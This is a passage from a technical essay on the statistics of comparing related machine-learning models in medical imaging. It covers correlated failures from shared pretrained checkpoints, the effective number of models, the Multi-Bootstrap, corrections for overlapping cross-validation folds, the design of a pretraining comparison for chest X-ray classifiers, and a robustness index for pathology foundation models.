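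Separating the effect of shared weights from that of shared training data would take several pretraining runs on each of several datasets, with every model tested on the same patients. No medical study seems to have measured shared failures this way. *Nanopath* (2026) reports part of this design, with three pretraining runs for each of two recipes for pathology encoders. Average scores had standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004 between runs, much smaller than the 0.027 difference between the recipes. The recipes' averages can therefore be compared with some confidence, but they don't show whether the runs fail on the same slides, because encoders with equal averages can fail on different ones.

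### Why a shared checkpoint makes joint failure more likely

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why sharing a checkpoint matters even when each group does its own fine-tuning. For a given patient, let *q* be the probability that a classifier fine-tuned from a particular checkpoint misclassifies that patient. Pretraining runs differ in the *q* they produce, and nobody knows in advance whether a run's checkpoint will have a low or high *q* for that patient.

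If *k* groups fine-tune the same checkpoint independently, the probability that all of them fail is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, which averages E[*q*<sup>*k*</sup>] over the possible checkpoints. If each group has its own independently pretrained checkpoint, the probability is (E[*q*])<sup>*k*</sup>. Because *q*<sup>*k*</sup> curves upwards as *q* grows, a rule known as Jensen's inequality gives

E[*q*<sup>*k*</sup>] ≥ (E[*q*])<sup>*k*</sup>.

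Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and there are three groups. With a shared checkpoint, the probability that all three fail is

(0.1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.063.

With separate checkpoints it is

((0.1 + 0.5) / 2)³ = 0.3³ = 0.027.

Sharing makes joint failure more than twice as likely, although each classifier fails 30% of the time with or without sharing. With ten groups, sharing makes joint failure about 80 times as likely.

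For two groups, the extra risk equals the variance of *q* between checkpoints, here 0.04. This corresponds to an error correlation φ of 0.04 / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19. So even a modest φ between pairs can make a large group of models much more likely to all fail together. If every checkpoint had the same *q*, the variance would be zero and sharing would add no risk.

The inequality compares averages over untested checkpoints. Once a hospital knows that a checkpoint has a *q* of 0.1 for patients like its own, three classifiers built on it will all fail with probability 0.001, which is much better than using three unknown checkpoints. The argument also assumes that the fine-tuning runs are independent once the checkpoint is fixed. If the groups share fine-tuning images, those images become another common source of failure.

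### When retraining helps and when only new data will

Cohen and colleagues show that when all the models fail on a patient, whether training another one helps depends on the cause of the failure. They imagine a table for a single patient, with a row for every random seed and a column for every training sample that the developers might have collected. Each cell records whether the model trained with that seed and sample makes a correct prediction for the patient.

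Sometimes the outcome depends mainly on the row. Most seeds get the patient right with almost any sample, and a few get the patient wrong. Retraining on the same data with a new seed then has a good chance of working, and the probability that *k* runs all fail shrinks exponentially with *k*. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for learners whose prediction, with the seed held fixed, changes between two training samples with probability at most *ρ*. If a single run gets the patient wrong with probability *q* below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of training samples,

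P(all *k* runs fail) ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.01 and three runs, the bound is 0.3³ = 0.027, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Retraining helps a learner this insensitive to its data because the remaining errors must come mostly from the seed, and a new seed gives it another chance to avoid them.

In other cases the outcome depends mainly on the training set. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual implant that changes how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. A random training set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with the implant. Every model trained on such a set may misread these patients, because the data contains no examples of them. Retraining with different random seeds wouldn't help. With 3,000 patients the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to 0.7%, though a model would probably need more than one example.

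If there are enough patients, the groups can also train their models on separate samples of them. Each sample then has its own gaps, and all *k* models fail with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. However, each model learns from fewer patients and may be less accurate.

Failures can come from the pretrained checkpoint as well as from the seed and the data. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a failure that comes from the checkpoint, but a new pretraining run on the same data sometimes can. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 75% of one model's reliable failures were also reliable failures of a second model from the same pretraining run. This share fell to 61% for a model from a new run on the same data and to 59% for a model trained on new data, so most of the remaining overlap probably came from prompts that are hard for any model of that size.

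A group can find out which kind of failure it has by checking the label, then changing the fine-tuning seed, the checkpoint and the training patients, one at a time and in that order. A new fine-tuning seed is unlikely to help with the images that all 50 of Lockfisch and colleagues' classifiers got wrong. But those classifiers had the same ImageNet weights and training images, so a model trained from another checkpoint, or from the same checkpoint on more varied data, might still classify those images correctly.

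## Calculating uncertainty when models are related

Changing the seed, the checkpoint and the training patients one at a time shows where a single failure comes from. The same sources of variation determine how much a study's average result could have varied, and therefore how wide its error bars should be. A study can generalize over a source only if it has sampled that source more than once, so the calculation has to start with which sources the claim covers.

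| Claim | What the study has to sample |
|---|---|
| This classifier beats that one at hospital C | Patients |
| Classifiers fine-tuned from this checkpoint beat those fine-tuned from that one | Patients and fine-tuning seeds |
| Pretraining on this X-ray dataset beats pretraining on ImageNet | Patients, fine-tuning seeds and pretraining runs |
| Pretraining on chest X-rays beats pretraining on photographs | Patients, fine-tuning seeds, pretraining runs and several source datasets of each kind |

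A claim about new hospitals in general also needs several hospitals, however many patients each one provides.

### Ten classifiers from one checkpoint

Suppose a classifier's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 between pretraining runs (σ<sub>P</sub>) and 0.01 between fine-tunings of the same checkpoint (σ<sub>F</sub>). A group that fine-tunes each of *P* checkpoints *F* times and averages the results has a standard error of

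√(σ<sub>P</sub>²/*P* + σ<sub>F</sub>²/(*PF*)).

The next table compares four ways to build ten classifiers.

| Pretraining runs | Fine-tunings of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0071 |

Even a thousand fine-tunings of one checkpoint would leave a standard error of 0.020, because they all share the same random variation from pretraining. That variation doesn't appear in the spread of their scores. Ten fine-tunings of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of about 0.01, and dividing by √10 gives an apparent standard error of 0.003, which is six times too small.

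The choice of test patients adds a third term to the variance, σ<sub>X</sub>²/*n* for *n* patients. If the classifiers' average correctness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3, 1,000 patients contribute a standard error of 0.0095. The total standard error for two fine-tunings from each of five checkpoints would then be about 0.013.

### The effective number of models

Another way to express this loss of precision is the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would give an equally precise average. If *n* scores all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, it is

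*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from a lemma that Nadeau and Bengio used for a related problem in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. If *n* scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

In the example, two fine-tunings of one checkpoint share the pretraining part of their variance, so ρ = 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.8. Ten such classifiers therefore count as 10/8.2, or 1.2 independent models, and adding more fine-tunings could not raise this above 1/ρ, which is 1.25. Ten classifiers made from five checkpoints, with two fine-tunings of each, count as 5.6.

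The lemma also shows why the problem is hard to detect from the scores themselves. The sample variance of correlated scores is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), which is a fifth of the true variance when ρ is 0.8.

ρ describes how two models' average scores would move together if the groups repeated the whole study with new pretraining runs. It can't be taken from the error correlations between models, because two independently pretrained models can fail on many of the same patients even when one model's average score doesn't help predict whether the other's will be above or below its usual level. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.81 that Chang and colleagues found between separate pretraining runs can't be used as ρ.

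Case-by-case correlations suit a different question, such as how much a panel of models gains by voting. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

The formula also applies only to averages, not to paired differences. A high correlation between the two versions of a model makes the estimated difference between them more precise. If ten checkpoints are each used to train one classifier with a new augmentation and one without, the relevant ρ is the correlation among the ten differences. This may be close to zero if the checkpoints were pretrained independently, in which case the ten pairs count as about ten independent observations.

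### Estimating the variation between pretraining runs

A real study has to estimate σ<sub>P</sub> and σ<sub>F</sub> from its own results. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, did this for BERT models of five sizes, pretraining each size with ten seeds and fine-tuning every checkpoint five times. The fine-tuning variance is the variance among runs from the same checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints. The variance among the checkpoints' averages would overestimate the pretraining variance, because those averages also contain some luck from fine-tuning. The correction is

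σ<sub>P</sub>² = (variance of the checkpoint averages) − σ<sub>F</sub>²/*F*.

With two fine-tunings per checkpoint in the running example, the averages would have a variance of about 0.00045. Subtracting 0.0001/2 leaves 0.0004, which is 0.02 squared.

These estimates have to come from the OOD test, because variation on the ID test can be much smaller. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, overall accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs on the same task and tested them on sentence pairs designed to defeat the common shortcut of assuming that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

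Zhong and colleagues also show how much accounting for the nesting can change a conclusion. They estimated a lower bound on the share of questions on which their largest BERT does worse than their smallest. The bound was 6% when they treated all 50 models of each size as independent, and 4% when they first combined the five fine-tunings of each checkpoint, leaving ten independent models per size. Combining the runs also slightly changed what they were measuring, so dependence may not account for the whole difference.

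### The Multi-Bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap of a model's score resamples only the test cases. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with the MultiBERTs, resamples the pretraining runs as well:

1. Arrange the predictions in a table with a row for each test case and a column for each pretraining run.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
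3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Score each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval.

If each checkpoint is fine-tuned several times, step 4 averages the resulting scores within the checkpoint, so they don't count as extra runs. If a patient has several images, step 2 should draw patients, keeping all of each patient's images together. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease prediction, resampled subjects together with all their records.

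To compare two methods, a group calculates the difference between their averages in each repetition. In a paired design, both methods start from the same checkpoints, and each repetition uses the same rows and columns for both. In an unpaired design, the methods have separate checkpoints, so the group uses the same rows for both but draws each method's columns separately. Drawing the columns separately treats the two methods' luck in pretraining as unrelated, which is cautious unless good luck for one method tends to come with bad luck for the other. The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

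Sellam and colleagues used the paired version to test a method for reducing gender bias. They measured bias as the correlation between how a model resolved pronouns and the real gender balance of 60 occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint further on text with the pronouns swapped at random. The new range, about 0.0 to 0.4, overlapped the original, but bias fell in most individual checkpoints. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

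The unpaired version tested whether pretraining on the swapped text from the start works even better. This took 25 new checkpoints, whose average bias was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the checkpoints that had only the additional training. The p-value depended on what the researchers resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

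An analysis that ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement.

With a single checkpoint, the table of predictions has one column. Step 3 draws that column every time, so the interval leaves out variation between pretraining runs, however large that variation is. The interval is still correct for that checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues compared two of their own checkpoints, which differ only in the pretraining seed. They trained 25 pronoun classifiers on each, and the average bias was 0.37 for one and 0.57 for the other (p = 0.009). If the checkpoints had come from two different pretraining methods, this difference would have looked like good evidence that one method produces less bias.

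Sometimes a method with several pretraining runs is compared with a rival that has only one checkpoint. In this case, Sellam and colleagues treat the rival's score as a fixed number and resample only their own runs. They found that their recipe beats the original BERT checkpoint by 1.9 to 2.9 points on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. This interval doesn't account for random variation in the original pretraining run.

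Their proof that the method works assumes many runs and a score that is an average over cases, such as accuracy. They expect the method to work for AUC too but haven't proved it.

### Two related checkpoints, the same patients

A hospital choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know about other pretraining runs. For this purpose relatedness is helpful, because two models that find the same patients difficult can be compared more precisely. If their scores for individual patients have standard deviations *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> and correlation *r*, the standard error of the average difference over *n* patients is

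SE = √((*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>*r*) / *n*).

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to check published claims. It reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, in which the best method typically led the next by 0.01. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but at most 13% had tested the difference for statistical significance. For each paper with enough information, the review calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This probability was above 5% for 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. Confirming a lead of 0.01 would require at least eight times the usual 500 test images for classification and ten times the usual 62 for segmentation.

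The papers seldom reported how closely the methods' results were correlated, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed an *r* of 0.67 for segmentation, the median among 19 methods in a public challenge. Choi and colleagues found much higher correlations, from 0.87 to 0.96, between segmentation models that shared an encoder or release.

Sanchez and colleagues extended the formula to comparisons of methods, each represented by one trained model. They added the variance between seeds for each method, δ<sub>A</sub>² + δ<sub>B</sub>², to SE². The next table applies both versions to a gap of 0.02 in Dice score on 100 patients, using their estimate of 0.197 for *s* and a δ of 0.01 for each method. Here *t* is the gap divided by its standard error, and the probability of a false claim is in brackets.

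| Correlation *r* | *t* without seed variation | *t* with seed variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.2 (11%) | 0.9 (18%) |
| 0.95 | 3.2 (0.1%) | 1.3 (10%) |

The bottom row gives strong evidence (*t* = 3.2) that one trained model is better than the other for patients like these, but only weak evidence (*t* = 1.3) that the method used to train it is better, because another seed could easily have changed which model did better. Repeating each method with five independent seeds would raise the second *t* to about 2.3.

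The extended formula assumes that the two methods' seed effects are independent, which Sanchez and colleagues justify by the separate training of the models. If both methods start from the same checkpoint, part of the luck is common to both and cancels. The added variance is then

δ<sub>A</sub>² + δ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*c*δ<sub>A</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>,

where *c* is the correlation between the seed effects. With *c* = 0.5, *t* rises from 1.3 to 1.7, and with *c* = 0.9 it rises to 2.6. Estimating *c* takes several pairs of models, each built from its own checkpoint.

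The formula may underestimate the uncertainty for methods that start from different checkpoints. The value of 0.01 summarizes studies that repeated the training on the medical task, where the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. If the study's claim is about pretraining, δ should also include the variation between pretraining runs.

### Overlapping training sets in cross-validation

Models can also be related because they were trained on some of the same patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide their data into ten parts and train ten models, each tested on a different part and trained on the other nine. Any two of the models share eight-ninths of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from these scores alone, because the observed variance depends on both the true variance and the correlation, and many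 combinations of the two would produce the same value.

Nadeau and Bengio get around this by assuming a value for the correlation. If a model's result on a case depends on the case and on the size of the training set, but not on which cases are in the training set, then the correlation between two scores is *n*<sub>test</sub>/(*n*<sub>train</sub> + *n*<sub>test</sub>). Putting this into their lemma gives a corrected variance for the average of *J* scores:

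*s*² × (1/*J* + *n*<sub>test</sub>/*n*<sub>train</sub>),

where *s*² is the variance visible among the scores. The usual formula has only the 1/*J*. For five-fold cross-validation the correction makes the standard error 1.5 times as large.

The correction is even more important when researchers repeat the procedure with new splits of the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, works through a comparison with 50 train-and-test splits, each with a test set one-ninth the size of the training set. The average difference is 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives *t* = 4.42 (*p* = 0.00006), while the corrected test gives *t* = 1.73 (*p* = 0.091).

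Biomedical papers rarely use such a correction. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that had used cross-validation scores to compare models, and found that 204 treated the scores as independent. The researchers also made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in each, choosing the labels separately. Models trained on the two copies have equal expected performance, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. The ordinary tests found one about 19% of the time with ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. Repetition raises the error rate because the tests count each new score as new evidence, even though the patients are the same.

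Zeng and colleagues also propose a test called SHARP, which splits the data into halves to produce pairs of independent results, so it can estimate the variance and the correlation separately.

Correcting for training data that overlaps across cross-validation folds doesn't account for pretrained weights shared between models. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) compares pathology encoders using Nadeau and Bengio's test, with the same test slides for every encoder in each fold, and corrects for making six comparisons. This is a sound way to compare those particular encoders, but if each one is a single pretrained checkpoint, the p-values don't apply to the methods that produced the encoders.

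Nadeau and Bengio's formula also doesn't fit a study that tests the models from all its folds on patients from one outside hospital, because every model is then tested on the same patients. A simple alternative is to average each patient's result over the models and then resample patients to get an interval. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not training patients.

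### Making the family the unit of analysis

The simplest way to handle many related models is to average the results within each family, such as all the classifiers from one checkpoint, and treat each average as the result of a single model. A bootstrap can likewise resample whole families instead of individual models.

A permutation test of whether pretraining on X-rays matters should also shuffle the labels "X-rays" and "photographs" among the checkpoints, so that all classifiers from one checkpoint get the same label. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the robustness gap between the two kinds of checkpoint is at least as large as the observed gap. With three checkpoints of each kind, there are 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With four of each kind, it is 1/70, or about 0.014.

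Gorbett and colleagues found that language models from the same family have more correlated errors than models from different families (0.36 against 0.26). Their 15 models gave 498 results, one for each pair of models on each dataset. These results aren't independent, because each model appears in dozens of them. If they were, the gap's *t* of −5.0 would mean a p-value below one in a million. To account for the dependence, the researchers shuffled the family names among the 15 models, which relabels all of a model's results together, and got a p-value of 0.006.

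Their analysis shows another problem with families of unequal size. Two of the five families contain only one model, so those models appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers excluded these two models, the gap narrowed, with averages of 0.36 and 0.30 (p = 0.017). When they also compared only models of similar size, they could no longer detect a gap (p = 0.56), though only 72 results remained.

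A mixed model (a regression with random effects) analyses all the classifiers together instead of averaging them first. For fine-tuning run *r* from checkpoint *c*, pretrained on source dataset *s*,

score = μ + β<sub>*s*</sub> + *u*<sub>*c*</sub> + *e*<sub>*r*</sub>,

where μ is the overall average, β<sub>*s*</sub> is the effect of the source dataset, *u*<sub>*c*</sub> is the checkpoint's own luck and *e*<sub>*r*</sub> is the luck of the fine-tuning run. The regression estimates the variances of *u* and *e* from the data. It can handle unequal numbers of classifiers per checkpoint, and it can include terms for other differences, such as image size. If every checkpoint has the same number of classifiers and there are no other terms, it usually gives the same answer as averaging.

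### When there are only a few families

All these methods become unreliable with few families. Suppose a new augmentation improves AUC in three families, by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the augmentation did nothing and each family's AUC were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would rise with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. This is the smallest one-sided p-value a sign test can give for three families. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five families, and with five, AUC must improve in all of them.

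Other rank tests have the same limit. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, reports a Wilcoxon test "only for completeness", because with three seeds the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25.

The bootstrap, by contrast, is overconfident. Every resample of the three improvements has a positive average, so the p-value is zero. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.05, the smallest and largest of the three values. An ordinary t-test gives a more sensible interval of 0.015 to 0.065, but it assumes that improvements follow a bell curve, which three values are too few to confirm. The Multi-Bootstrap is also overconfident when it has few columns to draw from. Sellam and colleagues used it on five pairs of checkpoints to show that longer pretraining raises accuracy on one task from 0.837 to 0.844, with a p-value below 0.001. A sign test on five pairs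 couldn't have given a p-value below 0.03.

Mixed models must estimate the variance between families, which is difficult with few families. If three checkpoints have scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.01 to 0.13. With ten checkpoints, it runs from 0.014 to 0.037. Sometimes the estimated variance is zero, and the regression then treats all the classifiers as independent, even those in the same family.

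### Trying several values for an unknown correlation

Biologists and climate scientists met this problem earlier. Related species resemble one another because they inherited traits from common ancestors. Bartoszek (2018), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, describes an earlier calculation in which 49 mammal species provided only about six observations' worth of information on the average of a trait. The formula allows a different correlation for each pair of species:

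*n*<sub>eff</sub> = **1**ᵀ*R*<sup>−1</sup>**1**,

where *R* is the matrix of correlations and **1** is a column of ones. It would work equally well for machine learning models whose correlations are known. Bartoszek points out that this number applies only to estimates of the average, and that the same species can contain more independent information about other things.

Climate researchers often weight a few dozen climate models equally, a practice called "model democracy". In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) list code shared by many of the models as a possible problem when drawing conclusions from the whole group. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2018) calculated that if every pair of models has correlation *r*, the variance among their predictions has to be multiplied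 by 1/(1 − *r*), the same factor as in Nadeau and Bengio's lemma. Jewson and Hawkins considered *r* effectively impossible to estimate, so they plotted British temperature forecasts from 15 models with *r* set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

A group with only one checkpoint of each kind can do the same with the variation between pretraining runs. Suppose the three pneumonia classifiers rebuilt from one checkpoint average 0.87 at hospital C and the three from the other average 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each set of three. The table shows how the evidence for the 0.05 gap depends on the assumed value of σ<sub>P</sub>. It ignores the error from sampling patients.

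| Assumed σ<sub>P</sub> | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.043 | 1.2 |

The gap stays above the usual threshold of about two standard errors as long as σ<sub>P</sub> is below 0.017. A value that low looks plausible if the classifiers behave like the pathology encoders in *Nanopath*, whose average scores had standard deviations of 0.0023 or less between pretraining runs. But each of those estimates comes from only three runs, and the language-model results suggest the variation can be much larger on an OOD test.

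## Designing and reporting a fair comparison in medical imaging

A group with only one checkpoint of each kind can only try several assumed values for the variation between pretraining runs. A group that can pretrain its own networks can measure that variation and also choose the source data. The design below lets such a group test whether pretraining on medical images makes a chest X-ray classifier more robust than pretraining on photographs.

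### The claim and the source data

The group first writes down a claim that its results could contradict: a ResNet-50 pretrained on medical images and fine-tuned to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) loses less AUC at new hospitals than one pretrained on photographs. Because the claim is about medical images in general, the study needs several pretraining datasets of medical images and several of photographs. With four of each, a permutation test can give a p-value as low as 1/70.

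| Medical sources | Photographic sources |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | ImageNet |
| CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 combined | YFCC-15M |
| RadImageNet | LAION |
| Tissue slides from TCGA, cut into tiles | Places (rooms, streets and landscapes) |

The group draws 300,000 images at random from each source and converts them all to greyscale at the same size. It pretrains every network with the same self-supervised method, so differences in labelling can't affect the result. It also removes any X-rays it finds in the photographic sources.

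Pretraining sources with the same number of images can still differ in variety. MIMIC-CXR has about six images per patient, and its 65,379 patients are too few to use only one image from each. It's simplest to report the number of patients and accept the lower variety as part of pretraining on medical images.

In this comparison, every network starts pretraining from random weights, because many medical checkpoints began as ImageNet checkpoints and would belong to both sides. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretraining schemes on 11 medical datasets. In two of the schemes, self-supervised training on medical images started from ImageNet weights. Starting from supervised ImageNet weights consistently raised in-distribution accuracy.

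### How to spend 16 pretraining runs

Suppose the drop in AUC at new hospitals has a standard deviation of 0.02 between source datasets of the same kind, 0.02 between pretraining runs on one dataset, and 0.01 between fine-tunings of one checkpoint. The group can afford eight pretraining runs for each kind of source and fine-tunes each checkpoint twice. The standard error of the difference between medical and photographic sources then depends on how it divides the runs:

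| Source datasets of each kind | Pretraining runs per dataset | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.015 |

Using eight datasets with one run each would give the most precise comparison, but the group couldn't tell variation between runs from variation between datasets. Four datasets with two runs each is a reasonable compromise and produces 32 classifiers.

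### Equal tuning budgets

The group tries the same number of settings for each source dataset, say 20 combinations of learning rate, training length and fine-tuning method. For each dataset, it then picks the combination with the highest AUC on validation patients from the hospital that supplied the fine-tuning data. In the controlled comparisons that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, freezing the pretrained weights, updating some of them and updating all of them each gave the best results only some of the time, so no fine-tuning method is a safe default.

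Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, used the same settings for every checkpoint when they fine-tuned networks to classify brain tumours on MRI. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. A DenseNet121 with RadImageNet weights failed in nine of ten runs and averaged 0.26, while the same architecture reached 0.97 from random weights. A ResNet50 with RadImageNet weights also scored 0.97. The researchers suggest that the DenseNet121 checkpoint, or the way they fine-tuned it, may have caused the failures. Testing a few more learning rates might have shown which explanation was right.

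The pretraining needs some tuning as well. Developers worked out most self-supervised recipes on photographs, and those settings may suit X-rays badly.

### New hospitals and altered images

The group fine-tunes on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and holds out some of its patients for the in-distribution test. The out-of-distribution tests use VinDr-CXR, TAIX Ray and at least one private cohort, none of which contributed to the eight sources. Before testing, the group decides which of the Aachen grades in TAIX Ray count as an effusion.

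Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so the group also alters the PadChest test images. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) tested classifiers trained on CheXpert while changing the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of the images by different amounts. In most cases AUC hardly changed, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold did, and they changed more for the convolutional networks than for the transformers.

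A vision transformer was much less stable when the researchers trained it from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, although its AUCs on unaltered chest X-rays differed by at most 0.02. A study that reported only AUC would have missed most of the difference. This design therefore includes sensitivity and specificity, at a threshold fixed on PadChest, as secondary measures. It also tests the models with a planted shortcut, like the text tags that Juodelyte and colleagues used.

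### The primary measure and the result that would count against the claim

The primary measure is the drop in AUC, calculated as a classifier's AUC on the held-out PadChest patients minus its average AUC at the new hospitals, with every hospital weighted equally. A poor classifier can have a small drop, so the claim that medical pretraining improves robustness also requires a higher AUC at the new hospitals. If medical pretraining raises AUC by the same amount everywhere, it improves the classifiers without making them more robust.

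Other studies use "robustness" differently. Bundele and colleagues, for instance, measured it by how well a model's features could flag images from an unfamiliar dataset, which is weak evidence of how well the model would classify those images.

The group averages the results of the four classifiers from each source dataset. This gives eight averages, which the group compares as two sets of four using a permutation test and a t-interval. The Multi-Bootstrap would understate the uncertainty with only two runs per dataset.

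The group also decides in advance the smallest benefit that would matter, say 0.02. If the whole 95% interval lies below 0.02, the result counts against the claim. This standard is hard to meet. With a standard error of 0.018 and eight source datasets, the interval extends 0.043 on either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero would be inconclusive. If the observed difference were zero, ruling out a benefit of 0.02 would take about 13 datasets of each kind. The design is better at detecting large effects, but it would still detect a true difference of 0.05 only about 65% of the time.

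If the group claims only that these four medical datasets are better sources than these four photographic ones, the standard error no longer includes variation between datasets and falls to about 0.011.

### A cheaper version with public checkpoints

Most groups can't pretrain 16 networks. The study by Kršul and colleagues is a good starting point for a design that needs less computing, since it used only public weights. They fine-tuned five architectures on three tasks (chest CT, brain MRI and fractures on X-rays) and repeated each combination ten times with matched seeds. ImageNet weights gave the best average F1 score in 12 of the 15 combinations of architecture and task. In the other three, the best weights were those pretrained on RadiologyNET, a collection of 1.9 million radiological images.

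Many of their p-values are 0.0117 or 0.0059, the smallest values possible with ten pairs of runs after correcting for six or three comparisons, respectively. In those cases, one set of weights performed better in all or nearly all of the ten pairs. This is strong evidence about the checkpoints tested, but each architecture had only one checkpoint per source.

The study also had no test at a new hospital, and at least the brain MRI test was easier than it should have been. Neighbouring slices look so alike that, after resizing, nine test images were identical to training images. The researchers moved those nine to the training set, but slices from the same scans had evidently been in both the training and test sets, and other pairs like them may remain.

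A smaller robustness study could fine-tune the public ResNet50 checkpoints for ImageNet, RadImageNet and RadiologyNET on PadChest, ten times each and with the same tuning budget, then test them at the same new hospitals as the full design. It would have to exclude TorchXRayVision's general-purpose checkpoints because they were already trained on PadChest.

If the medical checkpoints did better, the group could conclude that, when fine-tuned on PadChest, the RadImageNet and RadiologyNET checkpoints lost less AUC at these hospitals than the ImageNet checkpoint. It couldn't attribute the difference to the medical images, because the pretraining datasets also differ in size and labels (RadiologyNET's labels are 36 automatically generated groups). Repeating the study with InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 would add some evidence about the datasets, because each architecture was pretrained separately.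 Agreement among the three architectures would still happen by chance one time in eight.

### The robustness index in pathology

Readers of a published ranking start with a table of scores and have to work out what the models share. Pathology is a good field for practising this, because its foundation models have well-known rankings for robustness to differences between medical centres.

de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index behind these rankings. For each patch of tissue, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features according to the model. They then counted how many of those neighbours showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre:

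*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all patches. If the average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. A neighbour can count in both totals. Patches from the same slide always do, which pulls the index towards 1.

The test used about 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five centres. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1. A simple classifier using any one model's features identified the centre with at least 93% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy.

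An index near 1 doesn't by itself indicate quality. Features unrelated to either cancer type or centre would also score about 1, because the patches are spread fairly evenly over five of each. Readers therefore have to interpret the index together with accuracy, which de Jong and colleagues also report.

Their controls were good. They chose cancer types that each came from several centres, and centres that each contributed several cancer types, so that neither cancer type nor centre could serve as a proxy for the other. To test whether the centre caused mistakes, they examined the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer, using only the two cancers with patches from all five centres. By chance, a fifth of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre, but over 95% of the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2 did. They also checked whether the problem was limited to nearest-neighbour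 classifiers, and found that patches these classifiers got wrong because of the centre were also harder for logistic regression.

Differences between centres can have several causes, including staining and the scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's features for slides from five Dutch centres. Features from the three centres that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, while those from the other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters. Controlled experiments can isolate such causes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) varied staining and scanning and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

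### Does more training data make a pathology model more robust?

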